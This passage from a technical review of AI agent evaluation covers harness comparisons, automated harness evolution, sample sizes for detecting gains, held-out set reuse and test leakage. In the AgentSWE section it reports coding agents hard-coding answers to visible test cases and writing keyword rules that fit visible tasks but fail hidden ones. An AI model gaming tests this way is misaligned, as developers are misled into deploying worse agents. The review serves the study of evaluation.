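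*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, draws frontiers for a much larger set of agents, based on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks at a total cost of about $40,000. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, was on the frontier for only one of the eight benchmarks it was tested on. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on it for seven of nine. A higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rankings are out of date, but large differences in cost between agents of similar accuracy persist in newer work.

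The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built *AstaBench* (2025), a scientific benchmark, around such comparisons. It has more than 2,400 problems in literature understanding, coding, data analysis and complete research projects. Every agent can use the same two tools, a search engine for scientific papers and a notebook for running code. The search engine can exclude papers published after a set date, so the right answer does not change as new work appears. Sharing tools also keeps an agent from winning just because its developer has access to a better library of papers. The leaderboard marks agents that use other tools, and it calculates all costs from one set of prices so that later price cuts do not distort the comparison.

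Ai2 also released 22 types of agent as baselines, including ReAct loops. In the first results, its specialised agent, Asta v0, scored 53.0%, and the best ReAct agent, which used GPT-5, scored 43.3%. A ReAct agent with the smaller GPT-5 mini scored 31% at about $0.04 per problem.

Asta v0's ten-point lead may not be due to design alone. It sends each problem to one of five specialised helpers, which together use five models, none of them GPT-5. Ai2 later changed the instructions for its paper-search tasks to reflect the scoring more fairly, and general agents improved on one of those tasks. Asta v0 was unaffected because it had overridden the original instructions. Specialised design helped most with finding papers. Ai2's specialised paper-search agent originally scored more than twice as high as the ReAct agents at this, and it stayed well ahead after the instructions changed. On scientific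 questions, several commercial research agents did no better than a ReAct agent with a good model and a full index of papers.

### Coding agents with large and small harnesses

Guo and colleagues collected published scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. The model passed 76.8% of tasks with mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% with OpenHands, a far larger system with file editing, web browsing and its own Python environment. The difference is four tasks out of 500. Anthropic reported 80.9% with its own harness. These scores come from different sources and settings, so this is not a controlled experiment. Some of the tasks are also faulty.

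Harnesses made more difference to older models. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% on the same benchmark, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 33.6% to 53.6%. GPT-4o scored highest with Agentless, which moves the model through fixed stages of finding, fixing and checking a bug, without an interactive loop. A weaker model may benefit when software makes more of the decisions.

Dan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on all 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. They tested three models with mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. The Pi and OpenCode harnesses add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

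| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. The harness typically moved the average score by about 1.3 points and the model by almost four. Most scores were above 95%, which left little room for improvement, but the harness also made little difference to GLM-5.3 on 51 harder tasks, where it solved 43 or 44 with each harness. Inkling was the exception, solving 29 of the harder tasks with mini-SWE-agent, 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode. OpenCode's extra tools may have helped it slightly, while Pi's did not.

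The simple harness did not always use the fewest tokens, which are the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million with Pi. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million with every harness.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a much larger gap in token use. It tested two models with three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus passed 48% with Goose and 50% with both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 passed 38% with Goose and 46% with the other two. The largest difference, eight points, was barely within the range that chance could explain. But with Qwen, OpenCode used about 1.1 million tokens per solved task, roughly 40 times the 28,000 that Goose used. The ratio was about the same with MiniMax.

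Much of that ratio may come from how the harnesses count tokens. Goose reports only a total, while the OpenCode figure includes text that the provider had stored from earlier calls. OpenCode's totals work out at about 26,000 tokens per turn and Goose's at roughly 550 to 750, which seems low because an agent normally resends the conversation with every call, and the instructions alone would probably take up several hundred tokens. Vats and Golev acknowledge the difference in counting but consider the ratio sound. The similar pass rates are better established than the 40-fold difference in token use, although with 50 tasks the experiment could easily have missed a gap of five points.

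Models do not always score higher with their own developer's harness either. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed about 75% of the SGLang tasks with mini-SWE-agent. With their developers' products, Claude Opus 5 passed 69.8% in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 73.6% in Codex.

The pattern also appears on expert-written tasks outside ordinary programming. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) has 82 tasks that researchers wrote from their own experience, such as judging whether a dataset is still valid or recognising that a line of work is a dead end. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 68.3% with mini-SWE-agent, 64.6% with a larger harness called Hermes and 62.2% with Claude Code. The differences from mini-SWE-agent are three and five tasks, and two other models scored highest with Hermes. These results show no clear benefit from a larger harness, but they don't establish that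 the small one is better.

### Improving the harness automatically

Some developers now use a model to improve the harness, a method called harness evolution. An agent attempts a batch of tasks, a model reads the records of those attempts and rewrites the prompts, tools or control code, and the cycle repeats. A better score might come from a better harness or just from trying the same tasks many times.

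Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, separated these explanations using the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. All methods began with the same simple harness, which had a single Bash tool, and had a budget of five attempts per task. In one condition, the agent had to judge its own work. In the other, it could use the benchmark's tests to guide its changes and select a successful attempt. These are the average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini:

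| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the previous one | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolved across all the tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness rewritten for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

The scores with tests, except for the single attempt, count a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed. They allow a fair comparison between methods but don't measure how well an agent would perform without the answer key. Repeated attempts with an unchanged harness did best in both conditions. With tests, the evolved harness scored 69.7% on a single attempt, only about two points above the original.

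The simple formula can also greatly overestimate the success rate over repeated attempts. If every task had a 67.6% chance of success on each attempt, five independent attempts would solve 99.6% of them. The agent actually solved 82.0%, because some tasks were far beyond it and more attempts at those did little to help.

These totals omit a possible advantage of harness evolution, which is that a developer pays for an improved harness once and can reuse it, whereas repeated sampling costs five times as much on every future task. That advantage depends on the improvement carrying over to new tasks. Wang and colleagues tested this by evolving the harness on 45 tasks, using ten more to choose the best version, and trying it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. A test this small could miss a gain of a few points, but it gives no sign of a large one.

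*HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, reports stronger results for harness evolution. The average score rose by 14.5 points across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-9B improved from 53.0% to 97.0%. That rise is too large to be due to chance across 134 tasks, and it suggests that the original harness was a poor fit for a weak model.

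The average gain is less convincing. The team measured scores on the same tasks it had used to improve the harness, counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded, and reported the best of up to 15 rounds. Both the original and evolved harnesses had two attempts, but only the evolved one benefited from choosing the best round. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 rose from 45.5% to 63.6% by the third round, then fell to 50.9% by the fifth. The headline table shows a gain of 18.2 points, but the gain at the fifth round was only 5.4.

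*HarnessX* also kept several versions of the harness and sent each task to the version with the best past success rate. This raised GPT-5.4's score on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, from 73.8% to 87.4%. But when the past success rates come from the same tasks being scored, such a system's score can rise simply because it has recorded which version happened to work on each task. The paper compares its method with a fixed harness and with another way of evolving one, but not with repeated attempts at the same cost.

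### Where elaborate harnesses do better

Wang and colleagues suspected that a better harness could do little to improve results on Terminal-Bench, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve. They therefore tried ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games in which the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so aimless exploration lowers it.

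Each agent started with a specialised harness for visual games and had 2,000 actions per game. In one condition, the harness stayed fixed while the agent refined its play. In the other, the agent could also write new tools and notes for itself, such as a program that showed what had changed between two screens. When the agent could do this, the average score over 25 games rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents had the same number of actions in both conditions, but not necessarily the same number of tokens, so some of the gain may come from extra reasoning. On five longer games with a 12-hour limit, rewriting the harness added 6.4 points with Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.9 with GPT-5.4.

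Wang and colleagues began with a reduced version of the VISTA harness. They also tested the original, which lets the agent revise its notes but not its tools, and it averaged 59.3 with Claude Opus 4.8. VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 games with the newer Claude Opus 5, so those scores probably depend on the newer model as well as the harness.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared a ReAct loop with two more structured harnesses on five models. One had separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing, and the other wrote a complete plan before carrying it out. On 86 harder GAIA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role harness.

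That 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's web tool. When Starace counted those runs as failures, the gap shrank to 14 points. The three-role harness also helped Claude Haiku 4.5, and it clearly helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the affected runs were excluded. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained about six points and GPT-5.5 about two, which could be chance.

The agents also had different tools, with an interactive web browser for the ReAct agent and a search tool and text editor for the structured agents. Both structured harnesses helped Opus by a similar amount, so the reviewing role is unlikely to be the main cause. The gain may come from planning, the different tools or both. Starace also left the models' built-in reasoning off, which might make a written plan more useful than it would be in normal use.

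The structured agents cost no more to run than ReAct in this experiment. On the harder questions, ReAct made 22 tool calls per attempt on average, compared with about nine for the three-role harness and six for the plan-first harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the plan-first harness was the most accurate combination, at 86%, and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. A comparison with equal budgets would therefore have to give the extra attempts to the structured agents.

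Public results for Terminal-Bench 2.0 provide broader evidence that harnesses affect scores. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with scores from at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. GPT-5 scored 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with Codex. *How good is your harness?* analyzes the same benchmark statistically and reports that picking the best harness improved scores about as much as picking the best model. Some harnesses also worked better with some models than with others.

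This gain and the tiny harness effect that Dan and colleagues measured are different quantities, so they don't necessarily conflict. The gain from picking the best harness depends on the extremes among many public entries, and grows as developers submit more. Dan and colleagues measured the typical difference between three established harnesses, on tasks that their models nearly always solved.

Some of the public entries also had an advantage that would not carry over to new work. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% with Claude Code and 76.4% with Meta-Harness, a system that searches for better harnesses. Meta-Harness used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score because setting some aside would have left too few to guide the search, according to *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), which does the same. An unknown part of the 18-point gap may therefore come from fitting the harness to those tasks.

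### When a weak baseline flatters an agent

An elaborate agent can look good because its baseline has a worse model, fewer tools or less time, or because the baseline is poorly suited to the task. An earlier version of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that o4-mini solved 54% of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the coding harness SWE-Agent and 6% with a general-purpose harness. Anyone using the general-purpose harness as the baseline would credit SWE-Agent's design with the whole 48-point difference.

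A simple harness made for coding does much better than the general-purpose one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50% with SWE-Agent on those 50 tasks, and Guo and colleagues list it at 52.8% on the full benchmark with mini-SWE-agent, a much smaller harness. The sets of tasks differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the smaller harness clearly did not cause a 48-point drop. The general-purpose harness did badly because it was a poor fit for the job, so its score is little evidence about whether a good coding harness needs to be complicated.

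In the 2026 paper, specialised harnesses beat the general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons across two benchmarks. This is good evidence that tools should suit the task, but weaker evidence for elaborate planning or memory, because the specialised harnesses also had more suitable prompts and tools.

WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, has a similar problem. Guo and colleagues list GPT-4o at 13.1% in a "model only" setting and between 19.2% and 54.6% with various web harnesses. Many WebArena tasks require changing something on a website, so the "model only" score probably comes from a crude browser loop. The 41-point gap between that score and the highest one combines the benefits of a usable view of the page and of sophisticated search and planning. An evaluator could separate them by giving the simple loop the same page view and browser controls as the best agent and letting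 it retry until it had spent the same amount.

### When a simple baseline understates a model

A low score from a simple baseline can also reflect a technical mismatch. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compares models in several harnesses on 45 programming tasks. In 180 runs each with Codex, Qwen produced a patch the grader could process 106 more times than Kimi did. A run without such a patch fails before the grader can evaluate its code, so Kimi's score with Codex partly measures how well the two work together.

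Small settings can have a similar effect. In the study by Dan and colleagues, mini-SWE-agent stopped any command after 30 seconds, which could put a model at a disadvantage on a project that takes longer to build. Pi and OpenCode had no such limit, but their version of Node, a program for running JavaScript, differed from the grader's. The mismatch made the grader crash in 13 runs, all of which counted as failures.

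A simple loop may also favour some models over others. Ai2 found that GPT-5 did better than earlier models in a ReAct loop but worse in several of Ai2's specialised agents, and suggested that OpenAI might have trained GPT-5 for ReAct-style work. If so, running every model in the same simple loop doesn't give each an equal chance to show its ability.

How much this matters depends on the claim. A developer deciding whether an elaborate harness is worth using needs to know how well the simple one performs as it is, including where it fails. But a failure in one simple harness is weak evidence that a model cannot do something. Starace notes that METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds for this reason. Starace recommends trying at least one alternative harness. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, an evaluator who used only Pi would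 have put Inkling at 84.1%, and also testing with OpenCode would have raised that to 91.6%.

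## How fast can developers iterate before scores mislead them?

A developer who tests each change on 100 tasks can reliably detect only improvements of roughly 12 percentage points or more. If the developer keeps using the same tasks to choose changes, the scores also become higher than the agent would get on new tasks.

### What sets the pace

Run time and cost vary widely between agents. On *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find bugs in interactive software, Grok 4.6 in the Cursor harness averaged 12 minutes and $6.41 per task. Qwen 3.8 Flash averaged 102 minutes with almost the same pass rate. At those rates, running 100 tasks one after another with Grok would take about 20 hours and cost $641. Running 20 at a time would cut the time to about an hour but cost the same. With Qwen, 100 tasks would take more than eight hours even at 20 at a time, so a developer would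 get one result per working day.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected costs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The median cost per task was $3.26 on the leaderboard's 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and $0.44 on τ-bench's airline tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the cheapest agent cost $0.08 per task and the most expensive $32.

Grading adds more delay. Code can check a database or run tests quickly and cheaply, so Anthropic recommends it wherever it suits the task. Model graders cost more, and people have to check their grades occasionally. Human grading is slowest. At GDPval's rate of more than an hour per comparison, 100 comparisons would take three professionals most of a week.

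### Regression suites and capability suites

The number of tasks a developer needs depends on whether the suite is meant to catch new faults or measure new abilities. A regression suite contains tasks the agent already handles, so its pass rate should be close to 100%, and a drop suggests that a change broke something. A capability suite contains tasks the agent often fails, so its pass rate has room to rise. Anthropic moves tasks from the capability suite to the regression suite once the agent passes them reliably.

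A regression suite can be small if the agent passes nearly every task. Suppose an agent passes each of 50 tasks 99% of the time. One failure is common, but three or more will occur by chance in only about 1.4% of runs. If a bad change cuts the pass rate to 90%, three or more failures will occur in 89% of runs. Catching a fall from 50% to 41% with the same reliability would take roughly 350 tasks, because results near 50% vary much more.

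A regression suite works only if the agent reliably passes the tasks in it. A task that the agent passes 80% of the time will pass three runs in a row about half the time. If three passes are enough to move a task into the suite, the suite will fill up with tasks that later fail by chance, even when the agent hasn't got worse.

Either kind of suite can also lead developers to overcorrect an agent's behavior. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it included questions that needed a search and questions that Claude should answer from memory. If every question had needed a search, a version that searched for everything would have looked like an improvement.

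### How many tasks does it take to see an improvement?

The five-point standard error for 100 tasks at a 50% pass rate comes from the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of independent tasks. This standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%. If two such agents attempt separate sets of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their pass rates is √(5² + 5²), or about seven points.

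To plan a comparison, a developer also has to decide how often it should detect a real improvement. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for this. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ, the number of tasks is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V*/δ²

Here *V* is the variance of the difference on a single task. If two agents with pass rates near 50% attempt separate tasks, *V* is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Detecting a five-point gain then takes 7.85 × 0.5/0.05², or about 1,570 tasks for each agent.

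Giving both versions the same tasks reduces this number, because a hard task is usually hard for both. On each task, the difference is 1 if only the new version passes, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they get the same result. If the results differ on 20% of tasks, *V* is 0.20 − 0.05² = 0.1975, and the developer needs about 620 shared tasks. On those 620, the new version would pass about 78 that the old one fails, and fail about 46 that the old one passes. The other 496 tasks don't help the developer tell which version is better.

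| True gain | Separate tasks, per agent | Shared tasks | Cost of running both agents on the shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 150 | $970 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 620 | $4,040 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 1,740 | $11,300 |
| 2 points | 9,810 | 3,920 | $25,500 |

The table assumes 20% disagreement throughout and uses Ndzomga's median of $3.26 per run. For a three-point gain, it lists far more than the 2,200 runs of each version that would put the gain at two standard errors. With 2,200 runs, the developer would miss the gain about half the time, because the measured gain is as likely to fall below the true one as above it.

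Public leaderboards often rank agents on much smaller differences. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, compared all pairs of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. Their method, which compares all pairs at once, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6.3 points. The largest gap between neighbouring agents was 1.4 points, and no pair in the top ten differed significantly.

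Adding tasks doesn't remove errors in the grader. Dong and colleagues applied results from stricter tests, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's solutions that had passed the original tests. The rejection rate varied between agents by about two points, while neighbours on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. The original tests could not separate 23 of the top 30 agents from the leader. After the correction, only five agents remained in the leading group.

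### Why repeated runs add less than new tasks

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each combination of three models, two harnesses and two settings ten times on all of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task runs. For each combination, the highest and lowest of the ten pass rates were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. A developer who ran each version once could therefore mistake a chance difference of two or three points for an improvement.

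Variation between runs may be larger in long office tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the most variation in complex tasks that involve several applications. In such tasks, an early difference has more chances to change what the agent does later.

Bjarnason and colleagues still found variation when they set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next word each time. The setting also changed what they were measuring. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview passed 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

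Repeated runs are a better remedy, but they reduce only part of the uncertainty. Miller separates the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of tasks and one from chance on each attempt. If *x* is the agent's true pass rate on a task, σ² is its average variance from one attempt to the next, and it makes *K* attempts at each of *n* tasks, the variance of the overall score is

(Var(*x*) + σ²/*K*)/*n*

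Suppose true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Then Var(*x*) is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. Running each of 100 tasks once gives a standard error of 5 points, and running each four times gives 3.5. Even unlimited runs would leave 2.9 points, because a different set of 100 tasks might be easier or harder. A developer who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would report 2.5 points, which is lower than any number of repeats could achieve.

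Two versions can also get different results on the same task by chance. In this example, two runs of the same unchanged agent would disagree on a third of the tasks. With that much disagreement, detecting a five-point gain from single runs would take about 1,040 shared tasks instead of 620. Running each task several times reduces this problem. That is enough if the developer only wants to know which version does better on these exact tasks, but a claim about new tasks must also account for which tasks happened to be chosen.

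### Tasks from one template

Tasks generated from the same template are not independent either. An agent that misunderstands an instruction about overdue invoices will probably misunderstand the same instruction with different numbers. If each template produces *m* tasks and the correlation between results within a template is *r*, the variance of the score is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be for independent tasks.

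With ten templates, ten tasks from each and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 5.5 times as large. The standard error rises from 5 points to almost 12, and the 100 tasks give about as much information as 18 independent ones. Generating another 900 tasks from the same templates would barely reduce the error. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage. The correct standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 obtained by treating the questions as independent.

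Tasks that share an environment can also affect each other's results. Kapoor and colleagues found that WebArena's copy of Reddit limited how often an agent could post, so posting tasks were much more likely to fail when the agent attempted them one after another. A developer who saw several failures in a row might blame the agent for the website's limit.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Suppose a developer tries 50 prompts that are all equally good. Some will score higher than others by chance, and the developer will keep the highest. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of 50 will on average score 2.25 standard errors above its true pass rate. With 100 tasks and a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 points, so the chosen prompt would score about 61% on average.

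The inflation is smaller when all the variants attempt the same tasks, because an unusually easy set raises every score. If the correlation between errors is ρ, the best of 50 scores is 2.25√(1 − ρ) standard errors too high. Two versions that each pass half the tasks and disagree on 20% have a correlation of 0.6, which makes the inflation about seven points. Most of the inflation comes from the first few variants. With independent errors, the best of ten scores is already 1.54 standard errors too high, and the best of 100 is only 2.51 too high.

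The same thing happens if a developer runs one agent several times and reports only the best run, a practice that *SWE-rebench* (2025) warns against. A single run of the chosen version on new tasks gives an unbiased score, but only until the developer uses that score to make further changes.

Combining the apparent winners can do more harm than choosing one. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with a contest to predict yes-or-no answers. A contestant submits sheets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and then submits their majority answer to each question. In the simulation, the leaderboard scored 4,000 of the 12,000 answers. The final submission scored better than chance on those 4,000 but was right only about half the time on the other 8,000.

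After *k* submissions, the false gain from this method grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), while the false gain from choosing the single best submission grows only with √((log *k*)/*n*). Few developers would submit random answers on purpose, but one who tries 50 small prompt edits and merges every edit that raised the score is doing something similar.

### When coding agents do the iterating

Coding agents can now make these changes with little human supervision. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements. In ten of the tasks, the coding agent started with an empty folder and two visible test cases. It could submit versions, get scores and feedback, and try again. The researchers then froze the result and tested it on six hidden cases.

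In 11 of these builds, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of them had the answers to its two visible cases written into its code.

Overfitting explains only part of that drop. The hidden cases were designed to cover parts of the written requirement that the visible ones left out, so some agents may have lacked those features. Picking builds with high visible scores also guarantees some decline. However, Wang and colleagues later rebuilt agents for all ten tasks with a longer time limit per case, and the average score was still 70.3 on the visible cases and 31.5 on the hidden ones.

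Another part of the study tests overfitting more cleanly. The coding agents had to improve working agents on five existing benchmarks, with visible and hidden tasks from the same pool and the benchmarks' own graders. The average gain was 13.1 points on the visible tasks and 1.8 on the hidden ones. On PinchBench, two DeepSeek models wrote rules that recognised the visible task types by keyword and followed a prepared plan for each. Their agents gained 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible tasks but lost about 15 on the hidden ones, so a developer who saw only the visible scores would have replaced a better agent with a worse one.

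Adding more visible cases did not reliably solve the problem. In two of the build-from-scratch tasks, going from no visible cases to two raised the hidden score by about 30 points. Adding two more left the score unchanged in one task and halved it in the other. These averages are uncertain because each condition had only three builds. Scores also varied widely between builds under identical conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's three attempts at adding a feature to a tutoring agent scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5, so comparing coding agents at this kind of work requires repeated builds as well as repeated runs.

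### Can developers reuse a held-out set safely?

Statisticians have designed ways to reuse a held-out set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes one called Thresholdout, in which a program controls the developer's access to the held-out tasks.

Applied to agents, it would compare each new version's pass rates on the development and held-out sets. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, the program returns the development score, so the developer learns only that the two rates are close. If the difference is larger, the program returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops returning scores. The noise keeps the developer from learning much about any one held-out task.

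Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin, η. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. The best score can improve only about 1/η times between 0 and 100%, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the test set. The error in the reported best score is at most proportional to (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test examples. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*).

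Both guarantees assume that the held-out tasks are drawn independently from the population the claim is about, and tasks made from ten templates don't meet that assumption. Both also assume that the developer learns about the tasks only through the program. Anthropic tells developers to read records of failed runs, which is good advice for a development set, but reading them for a held-out set would reveal far more than a score. The methods also don't account for an agent whose results vary between runs, so submitting the same agent ten times gives it ten chances to beat the margin.

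Teams can also weaken the guarantee by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of held-out examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant uses. Developers who use separate Ladders but share their results would have the same problem.

The formal guarantees also require far more tasks than agent benchmarks have. Suppose a developer tests 50 versions and wants 95% confidence that the reported scores are within ten points of the true scores. Dwork and colleagues' formula requires more than a million held-out tasks, even with a budget of one, and Blum and Hardt's requires more than 30,000. These are worst-case figures that hold even against a deliberate attack, so ordinary development should need fewer tasks.

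Overfitting in real competitions can be much milder than in the worst case. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. The rankings hardly changed, because little overfitting had occurred. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a held-out set only to check whether a new version scores well above the last one are following the Ladder's rule without knowing it.

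A team could adopt that rule deliberately. One version of the Ladder needs no preset margin and shows a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. For 100 tasks on which two versions disagree 20% of the time, that threshold is about 4.5 points. This would hide most small, accidental gains, but also small real ones.

### How different should the held-out tasks be?

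A held-out set can reveal overfitting to the development tasks only if the two sets differ in the right way. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more its held-out tasks should differ from those its developers have seen. They propose four levels of generality and count how many of 33 agent benchmarks meet the standard at each. The examples here apply these levels to office work.

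| What the benchmark covers | What to hold out | Example for an invoice agent | Benchmarks that met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task in fixed conditions | More samples of the same kind | New invoices from the same generator | 1 of 2 |
| One task in changing conditions | Samples from different conditions | Invoices from a firm with another spreadsheet layout | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one field | Different tasks | Matching payments to a bank statement | 3 of 18 |
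| Any task in any field | Different fields | Legal or laboratory work | 0 of 3 |

The count is generous because it includes benchmarks whose makers had only said they intended to add a suitable held-out set. Seventeen of the 33 benchmarks had no such set and no stated plan to add one.

WebArena had no held-out tasks. Its leading agent at the time, STeP, passed 35.8% of the tasks, more than double the best baseline in the original WebArena paper. STeP's developers had written procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. For example, the agent opened a user's profile on the Reddit copy by adding a fixed ending to the site's address, which would fail if the site changed its addresses. This approach was reasonable for developers who wanted to combine known procedures, but it made the score a poor guide for choosing an agent for unfamiliar websites.

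More samples from the same source would not have exposed this weakness. In the invoice example, new invoices from the same generator would show that a prompt had scored best by luck, but not that the agent can read only one layout.

### Learning more from each run

A developer who can't run hundreds of tasks can try to choose more informative ones. Ndzomga suggests running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. The information that a pass or fail gives about an agent's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of passing, so it is greatest when *p* is 50%. Selecting tasks this way reduced their number by 44% to 70% on the benchmarks where the method was suitable.

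Suppose two versions disagree on 100 of 500 tasks, and 80 of those disagreements fall among the 200 tasks of medium difficulty. Running only those 200 tasks saves 60% of the cost. If the new version's advantage is spread evenly over the disagreements, its size in standard errors will still be nearly 90% of what it would be on the full set.

The subset ranks agents much more accurately than it estimates their scores. Across Ndzomga's tests, the rankings from the best selection methods had a correlation of at least 0.90 with those from the full benchmark. In the hardest test, where agents ran on a harness that wasn't used to choose the tasks, about one pair of agents in ten was still in the wrong order. Those agents varied widely in ability, so two versions of one agent would be harder to rank.

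Like other calibrated sets, a subset can become too easy for newer agents. It also leaves out the easy tasks that a developer needs to detect regressions. And some benchmarks have too few suitable tasks. SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, had only four in the required range.

*EarlyEval* (2026) shortens each run instead of dropping tasks. It stops an agent when further steps seem unlikely to change the result, and predicts that result from the work so far. The score includes the predictor's mistakes, which could be a particular problem for an agent that often recovers late in a run.

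Graded credit gets more information from a complete run. Some tests measure a quantity, such as how fast a program runs, and then reduce it to a pass or fail. Dong and colleagues propose keeping the quantity. If *J* is the agent's result, *J*₀ a baseline and *J*₁ a strong reference solution, the score is

log(*J*/*J*₀)/log(*J*₁/*J*₀)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. A run that fails the basic checks scores 0. Suppose that a database query originally takes eight seconds and the reference solution takes two. An agent that gets it down to four seconds scores 0.5, and one that reaches one second scores 1.5. With a pass mark of two seconds, the first would fail and the second would get no credit for beating the reference.

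Graded scores help most when nearly every leading agent passes. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, five models matched or beat the median human in 39. By that standard alone, the top ten models were statistically tied, but graded scores from the same runs separated them into three groups. Dong and colleagues also reran some Terminal-Bench tasks with three models that had tied on pass rate. In one task, every run passed, but Claude Opus 5's programs had a median speed-up of 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 times for the other two models.

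Graded credit can also make a comparison worse. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning contests, pass-or-fail scores separated the top ten into four groups. Graded scores separated them into only three, because a few extreme results added noise. Many tasks also have no suitable quantity to measure. Dong and colleagues found such a quantity in 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, and in none of the tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and τ²-bench.

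Weighted criteria like those in ExpertCrowd-SWE can give partial credit for tasks with several parts. Anthropic gives the example of a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. A partial score shows the developer that this agent is closer to working than one that fails at the first step. The score is less useful to a company deciding whether to deploy either agent, because neither processes the refund.

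## How do test answers leak, and which tasks resist leaking?

Test answers can reach an agent through its model's training data or through what the agent finds during a run. Tasks mined from public projects are the most exposed, because the answer is usually in the same project as the question. Fresh synthetic tasks and private expert-written tasks resist leaking better. But a model can learn the pattern behind the synthetic tasks, and evaluators who test a company's hosted model have to send the private tasks to that company's servers.

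### Published tasks and old source material

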